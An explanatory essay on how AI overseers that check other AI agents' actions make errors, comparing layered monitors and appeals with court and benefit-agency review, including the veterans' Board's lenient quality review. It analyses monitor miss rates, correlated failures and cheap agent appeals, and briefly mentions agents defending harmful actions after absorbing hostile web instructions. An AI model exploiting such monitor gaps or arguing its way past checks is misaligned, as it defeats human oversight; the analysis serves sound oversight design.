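# Appeals and Error Correction When AI Systems Oversee Other AI Systems

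## How errors pass through several layers of checking

In AI oversight of AI, one AI system checks what another writes or does. Companies use it because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages for someone, act too often for people to read every step. The checking system, or overseer, reads each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or gives it a score. Overseers make mistakes, so companies add more layers of checking, such as a second model, a human reviewer or a way for users to complain.

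Courts, benefit agencies and immigration tribunals faced the same problem long before AI. They make more decisions than anyone can reread, and some are wrong. They have relied mostly on appeals, in which an affected party asks someone to reconsider a decision. Some also run quality review, in which the institution picks decisions to check, whether or not anyone has complained. Lawyers and economists have argued for half a century about which mistakes each method can find.

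### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 1,000 of these are harmful, such as deleting a customer's records or sending a password to a stranger. The base rate, or the share of all actions that are harmful, is 0.1%. An overseer reads every action. It lets through 5% of the harmful ones (misses) and flags 2% of the harmless ones (false alarms).

If an overseer catches 95% of 1,000 harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of 999,000 harmless ones, it flags 950 harmful actions and 19,980 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in twenty is right, because harmful actions are so rare. If half of all actions were harmful, an overseer with the same error rates would be right in about 98% of its flags. An overseer's accuracy therefore doesn't show how reliable its flags are unless the base rate is also given.

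If the company blocked everything the overseer flagged, it would wrongly stop its agents about 20,000 times a day. So it adds a second layer, perhaps a slower and more expensive model, which rechecks only the 20,930 flagged actions. The second layer misses 10% of the harmful actions it sees and raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 855 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones, and releases the rest, including 95 harmful actions that the first overseer had caught. The recheck cuts false alarms by a factor of twenty, but it nearly triples the number of harmful actions that go ahead, from the 50 that the first overseer never flagged to 145.

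### Two ways of joining layers

Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two layers' miss rates, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for their false alarm rates. In the company's system both layers must agree before an action stops. A harmful action gets through if either layer misses it, and a harmless one stops only if both layers raise a false alarm:

$$M = 1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2), \qquad F = f_1 f_2$$

With the figures above, $M$ is 14.5% and $F$ is 0.1%. The company could instead let either layer block on its own. Then a harmful action has to slip past both, while a harmless one has two chances to run into trouble:

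$$M = m_1 m_2, \qquad F = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

Now $M$ is 0.5% and $F$ is 6.9%. This arrangement also takes more work, because the second layer has to read everything the first one allowed.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Actions the second layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer alone | 50 | 19,980 | 0 |
| Both must agree to block | 145 | 999 | 20,930 |
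| Either may block | 5 | 68,931 | 979,070 |

The comparison comes from an economics paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which studied organisations that accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, one unit can approve a project that another has rejected. If each of two reviewers approves a given project with probability $p$, the hierarchy accepts it with probability $p^2$ and the polyarchy with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. The polyarchy's probability is higher for good and bad projects alike, so polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones. For an overseer, accepting a project means allowing an action. The company's system is a polyarchy because either layer can allow an action alone, even though an organisation chart with the second layer drawn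 above the first would look like a hierarchy.

A later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), added committees and the cost of each extra evaluation. Suppose three overseers, each as good as the first one in the example, read every action, and the system blocks an action when at least two of them flag it. The formulas give about 7 misses and 1,180 false alarms a day. On paper, the committee beats the single overseer on both counts, but it requires three million readings.

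All these sums assume that the layers err independently, so that knowing one has made a mistake on an action says nothing about whether the other will. Three copies of one model with one prompt would come nowhere near that result, because they would tend to fail on the same actions. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two layers' misses. The chance that both miss a harmful action is then

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

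With $\rho = 0.3$, the system in which either layer may block lets through about 25 harmful actions a day, compared with 5 if the layers' errors were independent. In the system where both layers must agree to block, correlation between misses slightly reduces total misses, to about 125, but the same correlation between false alarms would raise the number of harmless actions blocked from 999 to roughly 10,100.

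Researchers have measured correlated errors of this kind between AI models. Such errors also undermine a common way of testing a second layer, which is to measure its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. A 5% rate measured this way is the wrong figure to use, because the only harmless actions that reach the second layer are the 19,980 that another model had already flagged as harmful.

### Appeals as cheap error correction

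An appeal is a layer that operates only when somebody asks for it. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of why this can be economical. He argued that people who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong, and that an appeals process uses that knowledge. If the wronged parties appeal and the others do not, the higher tribunal hears only a small set of cases, most of which contain a mistake. Raising the quality of the first decision, by contrast, costs money in every case. In the running example, a better first overseer would make it more expensive to check each of a million actions, while an appeals reviewer would see at most the 1,854 that the company finally blocked.

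The argument depends on parties appealing only when their cases were wrongly decided, and Shavell found a set of fees and penalties under which they would. The political scientist Edward Schwartz objected almost immediately that this pattern would not last. If only wronged parties appealed, a judge who knew this could reverse every appealed decision without reading the case. Everyone who lost would then appeal, and an appeal would no longer indicate an error. Shavell had anticipated this problem and proposed procedural rules that would bar judges from drawing the inference. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, replied that a rational judge would not follow such a rule. An AI reviewer has an advantage over a judge here, because a company can mix appealed cases with ordinary ones and not tell the reviewer that anyone complained.

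How good does the reviewer have to be for the sorting to hold? Cameron and Kornhauser (2005), in *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, give a condition that is easy to rebuild. Someone who rightly lost can pay $c$ to appeal for a prize worth $d$. The appeal succeeds only if the higher court fails to discover the truth, which it does discover with probability $\pi$. The appeal is a bad bet when $(1-\pi)d < c$, or

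$$\pi > 1 - \frac{c}{d}$$

If an appeal costs a tenth of what is at stake, the higher court must find the truth more than nine times in ten to deter people who rightly lost from appealing. Below that threshold, some of them appeal, and some of those appeals succeed. An AI agent can write an appeal in a few lines of text, so $c$, the cost of appealing, is close to zero and the reviewer would need to be close to perfect. Unlimited free appeals by agents will therefore do little to separate wrong decisions from right ones, unless the company gives agents a reason to hold back, such as a cap on the number of appeals or a penalty for hopeless ones.

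Cameron and Kornhauser also examine cases where only one side knows the truth. They find that a lower court without clear evidence should sometimes rule against the informed party, whatever the court believes, because that party will appeal if the ruling is wrong. The same reasoning supports having an AI overseer block an action when in doubt and leave the user, who knows what the action was for, to object. The argument is weaker when the agent is the one objecting, because an agent that has picked up hostile instructions from a web page may defend a harmful action as readily as a harmless one.

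In practice, a losing party's choice to appeal is an imperfect sign that the first decision was wrong. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). A failed appeal does not prove that the first decision was right, since appeal courts often overturn only clear mistakes, but the high failure rate makes it unlikely that only wronged parties appeal. Appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they appeal more often than is best for society, while other losing parties find an appeal too expensive.

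Shavell proposes offering a short preliminary review alongside the full appeal, and he uses invented figures to show when each is worthwhile. A full appeal costs society 100,000 dollars, a short review costs 20,000, and a reversal is worth 250,000. A full appeal with a 15% chance of success has an average benefit of 37,500 dollars, which is less than its cost. The short review separates cases with a 10% chance of success from cases with a 90% chance. With these figures, the short review is the better choice when the initial chance of success is between about 23% and 69%, and going straight to a full appeal is better above that range. Of the company's 1,854 blocks, 54% are wrong. If its costs were in the same proportions, it should give appeals against these blocks a quick check before an expert reviews them.

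Shavell (2006) later described a second benefit in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*. Adjudicators who expect review will decide more carefully to avoid reversal, so the threat of appeal can improve decisions even when no one appeals. An overseer model doesn't get this benefit by default. A reversal improves its later decisions only if engineers use the reversal to change the model, its prompt or its threshold.

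### Complaints come from one side

Suppose all 999 wrongly blocked actions lead to appeals, and the reviewer decides every appeal correctly. False alarms fall to zero, but the 145 harmful actions that went ahead are unaffected because nobody appealed their approval. The user got what they wanted, so they had no reason to appeal. The person whose password leaked may find out weeks later or never, and is unlikely to know that an overseer had a chance to stop the leak.

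Appeals against blocks can only turn blocks into releases, so they can reduce false alarms but not misses, and they may well increase misses. If the users behind the 855 correctly blocked actions also appeal, and the reviewer wrongly releases 10% of those actions, the number of harmful actions that get through each day rises from 145 to about 230.

Appeals in public agencies are skewed in the same way, often by law. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) points out that many statutes allow an appeal only by the person who was refused a benefit, so approvals are rarely reviewed. An agency that measured its errors by its appeals would learn about wrongful refusals but almost nothing about wrongful payments.

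For the same reason, the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes, is a poor guide to the error rate. If 100 of the company's users appeal and 80 win, the reversal rate is 80%. But 54% of all final blocks are wrong, as are 0.11% of all the day's decisions. All three figures are correct, but the reversal rate depends heavily on which 100 users happened to appeal.

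### Who appeals: the American immigration courts

Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, tested whether appeals catch the decisions most in need of correction. Immigration judges in the United States decide whether the government may deport someone, and the losing side may appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court. Hausman obtained the government's case database through a freedom of information request. It covered more than two million cases between the early 1990s and 2014, according to Stanford News (2015), in *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness*.

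Within one court, some judges were up to three times as likely as their colleagues to order deportation, and in some courts the choice of judge could change a person's chances by as much as forty percentage points. Assignment was not purely random, and Hausman accounted for this. Gaps that large between judges with similar cases mean that many decisions were wrong in one direction or the other, although the data don't show which ones. If appeals filtered out these errors, the Board and the federal courts should have reversed the harsher judges more often, but neither did.

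Hausman attributes this to how quickly judges decided cases. Harsh judges often ruled before the person had found a lawyer or applied for permission to stay, while some judges let cases run up to two years longer on average than others in the same court. Immigrants without lawyers almost never appealed, so the harshest judges' most doubtful orders tended not to reach the Board, and the orders it did see from those judges looked no worse than anyone else's. In effect, the first decision-maker was selecting which of its own decisions would be reviewed, though not necessarily on purpose.

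The government's appeals also support this explanation. It appealed less than a tenth as often as immigrants did, but when it appealed, the Board did reverse lenient judges more often than harsh ones. Shavell's mechanism seems to have worked for the government, which always has lawyers and so could use it.

Detention probably makes the selection worse, but Hausman's figures do not measure that because he studied only people who were never detained. Ho and colleagues say detention affects whether a person appeals, however flawed the order is. *Why Does Representation Matter?* (Berberich and Siulc, 2018) reports that around 30% of detained people had a lawyer in the years before it was written. Since people without lawyers seldom appeal, detained people probably appeal less often than their cases deserve.

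Governments can also change who appeals by changing the rules. In February 2026, the Executive Office for Immigration Review cut the time for appealing to ten days and made summary dismissal the default, with full review at the Board's discretion (*Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals*, 2026). A federal court struck down part of the rule in March, and the deadline went back to 30 days (Immigration Policy Tracking Project). Several other provisions were still out of force in June (Sury, *New BIA Procedural Rules*, 2026). If the ten-day limit had survived, there would very likely have been fewer appeals, and so fewer reversals, even if judges' decisions had not improved.

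The same selection can arise with AI agents. Some of the 999 wrongly blocked actions affect companies whose engineers watch the logs and complain within the hour. Others affect people who run agents overnight and see only that a task failed. Appeals will correct the errors that affect the first group, and a company that tunes its overseer on the appeal record will keep tuning it for that group.

### Mashaw's case for sampling

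Hausman proposed that the Board also review cases picked at random, as the Social Security Administration's appeals body already did, because random selection does not depend on who complains. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that benefit agencies set up statistical systems to check the quality of their decisions. Mashaw wrote the supporting report, and he called appeals "mysteriously selective". *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) reports that federal courts review only about 3% of the decisions of Social Security's judges and about 0.03% of those of the Medicare appeals office.

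Mashaw's alternative was to review a sample of cases. As Ho and colleagues recount his reasoning, this takes less work than reading every case, and a properly drawn sample reveals patterns that let an agency tell random errors from systematic ones. A systematic error is a mistake that recurs because of a rule, a prompt, a model or a misunderstanding that several reviewers share. Suppose the company reads 100 of its blocks, chosen at random, and finds that 54 were wrong. If the 54 have nothing in common, the company may be able to do little except buy a better model. If 40 of them involve agents clearing out temporary files, changing one instruction could prevent hundreds of false alarms a day. An appeal by one of those users would have released a single action and left the instruction unchanged.

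Mashaw even saw a drawback in checking everything, because an agency that corrects each error as it comes up is under less pressure to find out why errors recur. In a 1974 article, he called the work of measuring and repairing a whole system the "management side" of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) revives the idea for American civil courts, where millions of people without lawyers have formal rights, including the right to appeal, that they cannot use in practice.

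With simple random sampling, reviewers can spend most of their time on decisions that are almost certainly right. Of the 998,146 actions that the company allows each day, 145 are harmful, about one in 6,900, so reviewers need a very large sample to learn much about misses. Ho and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which the agency divides its cases into groups and draws more heavily from those where it suspects trouble. In the company's case, the second layer released 19,076 actions that the first had flagged, and 95 of them were harmful, or about one in 200. Of the 979,070 actions that no layer ever flagged, 50 were harmful, or about one in 19,600. A reviewer who reads only the released actions will find misses nearly a hundred times as fast as one who reads only the never-flagged actions, but will learn nothing about the 50 misses in that second group.

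## Veterans' benefits: random quality review that did not reduce errors

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has checked a random sample of its own decisions since 1998, much as Mashaw recommended. The Board decides appeals from veterans who disagree with a VA regional office, mostly about disability payments. Veterans who lose there can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA. The court can uphold the Board's decision or reverse it, though outright reversals are rare. It commonly remands cases, which means sending them back for the Board to decide again.

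One aim of the sampling programme was to reduce the number of decisions the court sent back to the Board. It failed to do so, which researchers could show because the Board had selected the cases at random.

### How the Board checks a draft

Staff attorneys review a random sample of draft decisions after a judge signs them and before the Board sends them to veterans. If the attorneys find a legal error, they write the judge a memo so the judge can correct the draft before it becomes final.

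The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this process in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023). According to the report, the attorneys follow checklists and look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", because officials want them to respect the judges' discretion. An attorney who suspects an error raises it at a meeting of the review office, and the office sends the judge a memo only if its chief and most of its attorneys agree. The judge can follow the memo, ignore it or ask for reconsideration. Even if the Board's chief counsel upholds the finding on reconsideration, the judge decides whether to change anything.

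So the reviewing attorneys can only advise. An error survives if the draft isn't selected for review, if the reviewing attorneys overlook the error or think it debatable, or if the judge disagrees with them. The review office also compiles a monthly digest of the errors it has found, which the chief counsel's office sends to judges and attorneys. The review office holds training sessions on recurring errors.

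### A comparison made possible by chance

*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random selection of drafts as a natural experiment. It drew on the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, when the Board selected 5–10% of drafts for review. One of the paper's four authors, David Ames, had been chief of the review office.

People who appeal differ from people who don't, as Hausman found in the immigration courts, so it is hard to learn much from comparing them. Because drafts were chosen for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have had, on average, the same mix of judges and claims, and the same number of mistakes before review. If the memos were removing the mistakes that lead to remands, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them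 back.

Precise estimates showed that quality review had no appreciable effect on appeals, remands or reversals. Even when an attorney found no errors in a draft, the veteran was about as likely to appeal as one whose case nobody had reviewed.

A rough calculation suggests that the study was large enough to detect a modest effect. Five per cent of 600,000 cases is 30,000 reviewed drafts. Around 1999 and 2000, veterans appealed about one Board decision in ten to the court, according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002). At that rate, about 3,000 of the reviewed decisions would have reached the court. With a remand rate near 75%, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the study would very probably have detected a three-point fall in the remand rate.

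In those years the Board reported errors in 5–9% of the decisions it reviewed, so more than 90% of reviewed drafts went out without a memo. If the court would have remanded every faulty draft, the memos had fixed them all, and veterans had appealed them as often as any others, the remand rate would have fallen by only 5–9 percentage points. Ho and colleagues found nothing close to that, which suggests that the few memos the attorneys wrote prevented few remands.

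The comparison would miss any improvement that both groups shared. A judge who reads the monthly digest may write better decisions from then on, whether or not the draw picks them. The court's figures show little sign of this. It remanded or reversed, at least in part, about 67% of the Board decisions it decided on the merits in 1999 and 2000. From 2019 to 2022, it remanded over 80% of appealed cases in whole or in part. The two figures are counted differently, and the law changed in between, so the rise may not mean that decisions got worse. But after twenty years of digests and training, judges do not seem to have learned how to avoid remands.

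### An accuracy rate of 94%

For more than a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a fellow, reports that when veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

The Board can be accurate overall even if the court remands most of the decisions that veterans appeal. Suppose the Board issues 100,000 decisions, veterans appeal 8,000 of them and the court remands 6,000. If those 6,000 were the only faulty decisions, the Board would be right 94% of the time, and veterans would be appealing all the faulty decisions and few of the sound ones, much as Shavell's theory predicts. The Board hinted at this defence in its reply to GAO, which pointed out that veterans appeal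 less than 8% of its decisions.

The defence doesn't work for decisions that the attorneys had already read. If they had been finding the same faults as the court, the decisions they passed would have done well there. Ho and David Marcus give a more direct comparison in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. Looking at the same decisions, the Board's attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. Veterans' choices about which decisions to appeal cannot explain this gap, because both groups read the same decisions. Some of it may come from how hard each side looked, since the veterans' lawyers had searched each decision for faults and pointed them out to the court. But a sixfold difference is still large for specialists whose whole job was to find such faults.

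### Why a strict reviewer was unwelcome

Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because its two purposes conflicted. Each memo let a judge correct a decision, but it also counted as an error in the Board's published accuracy rate. A stricter team would have corrected more drafts but reported a lower accuracy rate. The Board set the standard, counted the errors and published the rate, and its performance measures affected its funding. Until May 2002, some Board members who decided appeals also helped review accuracy.

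In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues also argue, from interviews and agency documents, that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". Because this claim is about motive, it is less certain than the comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases. Reported accuracy can also be inflated without anyone acting in bad faith. If managers are answerable for an accuracy target, slight pressure on reviewers to leave out errors they are unsure about is enough.

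The pressure affected the standard of review, or how clearly wrong a decision must be before a reviewer counts it as an error. In their 2021 report on quality assurance, Ho and colleagues discuss a "predictive" standard, under which reviewers ask whether a court would reverse or remand the decision. Judges are more likely to respect a test that comes from outside the agency. The test also gives people who would never have appealed some of the protection of an appeal. In its 2002 annual report, the Board described its own test in similar terms.

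Changing what counts as an error can change the accuracy rate for the same decisions. In 2001 the Board's reviewers failed a decision for a single fault in any of six areas, including format, which covered grammar and spelling. Format accounted for about 38% of the faults they recorded. The Board reported 87% accuracy that year, but the rate rose to 92% when GAO asked it to exclude format faults. GAO recommended counting only faults likely to lead to a reversal or remand, because trivial faults can hide serious ones, and the Board agreed in principle.

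That change was sensible, and the Board discussed it openly. But Ames and colleagues found that the standard also weakened without anyone formally changing it. Reviewers were supposed to predict what the court would do, but they graded far more leniently than the court did.

Reviewers were not to record an error when two competent judges could reasonably disagree about the evidence. They explained their doubts to the judge, but even in 2002 the Board did not store those explanations in its review database. The Veterans Benefits Administration, which runs the VA's regional offices, had just begun to record such cases separately to look for patterns. A company using an AI overseer could likewise log the decisions that its human reviewers found doubtful but did not mark as wrong. Those cases would show where the overseer's instructions are unclear, without counting toward its error rate.

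The accuracy rate also seems not to have depended on how fast the judges worked. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and it reported 94% accuracy for 2018. One judge suggested to the researchers that standards had slipped, saying, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." In 2017, about 100 staff attorneys had told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board's management, partly because of its increased production quota.

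### How many drafts to read

The Board's sampling was better than its definition of an error. It wants to know its accuracy each month to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Suppose the true accuracy is $p$ and the attorneys read $n$ drafts chosen at random. The share of drafts they pass will vary by chance from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In about 95% of samples, that share will lie within $z = 1.96$ standard deviations of $p$. Setting this distance equal to the desired margin $e$ and solving for $n$ gives the sample size:

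$$e = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

For appeals under its older procedure, the Board assumes an accuracy of 90%, so $n = 3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0025$, or about 138. It reads about 137 drafts a month from these appeals. For appeals under a newer procedure, in force since 2019, it assumes 87.5%, which gives 168. A sample can be slightly smaller when it is a noticeable share of all the cases. With 6,000 cases a month, this correction reduces 138 to 135 and 168 to 164, the number the Board uses. Twelve monthly samples of 137 reduce the margin of error for the year to about 1.5 points.

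A random sample of about 138 drafts would give nearly the same precision for six million decisions as for 6,000, which is why random sampling suits institutions that make many decisions. Reviewing more drafts adds little precision, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many. A separate GAO audit found that the Veterans Benefits Administration was reviewing 39% more claims than its precision target required, which by the formula narrows the margin by only about 15%. The extra work took staff away from checking the kinds of claim most prone to error.

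Measuring rare errors requires much larger samples, because a margin of error of five percentage points is useless when the error rate is far below 1%. In the first section's example, 145 of the 998,146 actions that the company allowed each day were harmful. To estimate that rate to within half its value, reviewers would have to read roughly 100,000 allowed actions.

### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

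Sample size controls only the error that comes from chance. Let $d$ be the share of decisions that the court would find faulty if it read them all, and let $s$ be the share of those faults that the Board's attorneys record. If they never flag a sound decision, the published accuracy settles around

$$A = 1 - s\,d$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $d$ is 36% and the attorneys record one fault in six. The published accuracy would then be 94%, although only 64% of decisions would satisfy the court. Reading ten times as many drafts would narrow the margin of error around 94% but would not bring the estimate closer to 64%.

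It is also impossible to tell from $A$ alone whether decisions are getting better. If $d$ stays at 36% but the attorneys go from recording one fault in four to one in seven, published accuracy rises from 91% to about 95%. This is reviewer drift, a change over time in how strictly a reviewer judges the same kind of item. An institution can detect it by having someone else recheck part of the reviewers' work, as the American food assistance programme does.

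Jurisdiction errors, in which a judge decides something the Board had no power to decide, fell from about 20% of all recorded errors under the newer procedure in 2020 and 2021 to 4% in 2022. Officials told Curda's team that they did not know why. Judges may have stopped making the mistake, but the drop might also be drift in what reviewers record.

A company that audits its AI overseer can have the same problem. If reviewers mark the overseer wrong only for indisputable mistakes, its score will be high and will rise as the reviewers become more lenient. The company would do better to let people who do not have to report the score define what counts as an error, and to compare the reviewers' verdicts with later outcomes, such as harm from actions the reviewers had approved.

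Sampling also leaves most errors uncorrected. In the 2022 fiscal year, the attorneys read 1,779 drafts under the newer procedure and found errors in 144, or 8.1%. From this, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions contained an error, even by the Board's forgiving definition. If every judge had followed every memo, the programme would have corrected only 144 decisions. Any larger benefit had to come from learning why the errors occurred, which the Board had not systematically analysed. In almost a third of the errors recorded from 2020 to 2022, a judge had needlessly sent a case back to the regional office. Officials suspected that judges were applying the old procedure's rules to new cases because they believed this helped the veteran, but the officials had not formally studied it.

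The Board's record-keeping was also weak. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for 2019 and 2020, and when staff rebuilt the figures from old memos and emails, the results did not match the rates the Board had given GAO. It had two error counts for 2020, 208 and 199, and could not explain the difference. It also did not track whether judges had corrected the errors in the memos.

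### What a remand proves

The Board has a serious objection to using the court's remands as a measure of its errors. It told GAO that the court reverses only one or two dozen Board decisions a year, out of 7,000–9,000 appeals. In most remands, the veteran's side and the VA's lawyers file a joint motion, and the court's clerk grants it without a judge examining the case. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concern inadequate explanation, which the Board considers a subjective ground. Some remands follow a change in the law after the Board's decision.

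The Board has a point about outcomes, because a remand rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the appealed refusals were wrong. A judge whose decision is remanded for lack of explanation may explain it better and refuse the claim again. To learn how often the court's remands help a wrongly refused veteran, we would need to know what share of remanded cases end in a grant of benefits, and the Board had no data on this in 2002.

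The low reversal rate is no better as a measure of accuracy, because the court may set aside the Board's findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". The court must accept a finding that has a plausible basis in the record, even if its judges would have decided differently.

The objection does much less to weaken the case against the quality review programme. Reducing remands was one of the programme's stated goals. Its 2002 criteria included whether the judge had clearly explained the decision, so a poor explanation was an error by the Board's standard as well as the court's. Court officials told GAO that in a joint motion, the VA generally acknowledges a mistake or agrees that the case needs more information. Remands made up almost 14% of the Board's workload in 2022. The Board must deal with them quickly, so other veterans wait longer whatever the eventual outcome of the remand.

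Selection is a weak objection here too. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, but they chose from both the reviewed and the unreviewed group, and the random draw had made those groups alike. According to a later report by Ho and colleagues, the 2019 study found that errors were about as common among decisions nobody appealed as among all decisions, which is some evidence that veterans were not picking out the worst ones. If the Board's attorneys judged those errors, the finding reflects their leniency and cannot show how the court would have treated the decisions that never reached it.

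### Changes since the audit

GAO made four recommendations in 2023, and its follow-up notes, which run to July 2025, list two as carried out. In December 2024 the Board adopted a written procedure for calculating what it now calls its "quality assurance rate". A second official certifies the figures, and staff must keep the underlying data. The Board also now uses the memos to ask judges to say, within ten days, whether they will correct the error. It reports the answers as a compliance rate, which it says has been high, according to the notes to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The rate includes judges who only promise a correction, so the Board would have to check the issued decisions to know how many errors its judges fixed.

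The other two recommendations were still open. One was to plan how to find out why common errors and remands occur. The Board had hired a consultant to write the plan and was sending judges monthly reports on their remanded cases in the meantime. The other was to study how consistently judges decide similar cases. The Board rejected it, arguing that judges must be independent and that facts differ between cases. GAO replied that a study would not force any judge to change a decision and could reveal a shared misunderstanding of the law. In 2002, GAO had suggested studying consistency by giving many adjudicators the same invented claims and comparing their answers.

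None of the four recommendations directly calls for the Board to bring its standard of review closer to the court's. The court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, which uses data up to fiscal year 2025. A bill introduced in the U.S. House during the 2025–26 Congress would require the Board, before issuing a decision, to correct any error its reviewers find, as far as practicable. When the court remands a decision, the Board would also have to tell the staff who drafted it and give them a copy of the court's order.

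## Social Security disability: using appeals to find errors that repeat

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays benefits to Americans who cannot work because of a disability, had much the same trouble as the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Its Appeals Council and the federal courts sent thousands of decisions back each year, but by the early 2000s these remands had done little to change how judges worked, and the usual reasons for them were nearly the same as before. Small random quality reviews had done no better. From 2008 the Council recorded its reasons for remand in a computer-readable form, counted them, and used the counts to decide whom to train and which rules to rewrite.

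*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how this came about. Ray was a senior judge on the Council and helped build the programme, so he knew it well and had reason to view it favourably. His account of the earlier failure rests largely on his own experience. Many of his colleagues recognised the same recurring faults, but the Council's analysts described them in free text, so nobody could measure how common each fault was or use such figures to argue for a change in policy.

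### From application to federal court

A state agency collects the medical records and makes the first decision on a claim. In most states, an applicant who is refused can have a different team reconsider. An applicant who loses again can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA official who takes new evidence and decides the claim afresh. SSA sends no lawyer, so the judge must both help the applicant present the claim and look for its weak points. The judge then instructs a decision writer, who drafts the opinion without having attended the hearing.

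The test for disability has up to five steps. The judge asks whether the applicant is working, whether the impairment is severe and lasting, and whether it is as serious as one of about 200 listed conditions. If those questions don't settle the claim, the judge asks whether the applicant could still do a previous job or any other job that exists in significant numbers.

An applicant who loses at the hearing can appeal to the Appeals Council, which may decline to review the case, decide it or send it back for further action. The applicant can then sue in federal district court. The court must uphold the decision if it is supported by "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person would accept as adequate.

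*Social Security Litigation in Federal Courts* (Bourns and Sheffner, 2017) reports that in 2015 SSA received about 2.7 million applications and 730,000 hearing requests, but only about 18,000 disability cases reached the federal courts. The courts remand about 45% of these cases, or roughly 8,000 a year, which is five or six for each of SSA's approximately 1,500 judges. A judge who decides ten or more cases a week therefore learns of a remand only once every two months or so, sometimes years after deciding the case.

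New rules did not solve the problem either. Courts had complained that judges did not explain their conclusions, so in 1996 SSA issued a series of rulings on what an explanation must contain. The courts kept remanding cases at a high rate, now because judges had not followed the rulings.

### Two judges in one office

In the last three months of 2012, one judge in SSA's Atlanta office granted 72 of 81 claims (89%), and another granted 7 of 37 (19%). In *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals*, Krent and Morris (2016) looked at offices whose names begin with A, and this was the widest gap they found. Offices are supposed to assign cases at random, so the two judges should have had similar claims. With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points, but not one of 70.

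Judges' grant rates also varied widely across the country. From 2009 to 2011, their yearly rates averaged 56% but ranged from 4% to 98%, with 95% of them between 26% and 85%. For a judge who decides 500 cases a year, chance alone would usually move the rate by no more than about four points either way. Regional differences in applicants' conditions explain some of the spread, so a gap within one office is better evidence that judges differ.

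The Atlanta gap also sets a minimum on how many mistakes the two judges made. Suppose that both received the same mix of claims, that every claim has a right answer, and that a share $q$ of the applicants deserve benefits. A judge who grants a share $g$ must be wrong in at least $|g-q|$ of cases. The two judges' error rates, $e_1$ and $e_2$, therefore satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 \;\ge\; |g_1-q| + |q-g_2| \;\ge\; |g_1-g_2|$$

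The two error rates must add up to at least 70 percentage points, whatever $q$ is. But the gap does not show who made the errors. The strict judge could have made all the errors if 89% of the applicants were disabled, and the generous judge could have made them all if 19% were. Equal grant rates would not prove accuracy either, because two judges could each grant half of the same set of claims and disagree about every one.

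The weakest assumption is that every claim has a right answer. Many claims involve pain or mental illness, and no laboratory test can settle them. Ho and colleagues accept that some variation is unavoidable when judges have discretion, and they treat a wide gap between judges as a reason to investigate. One judge may have misunderstood a rule, or the rule may be so vague that careful people read it differently. Judges also told Krent and Morris that some colleagues grant claims because a grant is quicker to write up than a refusal. This explains little of the national variation in grant rates, since the number of cases a judge decided accounted for only about 2% of it.

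Appeals would give an unbalanced picture of the Atlanta office, because applicants almost never contest a grant. That left them at most 9 of the generous judge's 81 decisions to appeal, compared with 30 of the strict judge's 37.

### Giving each error a code

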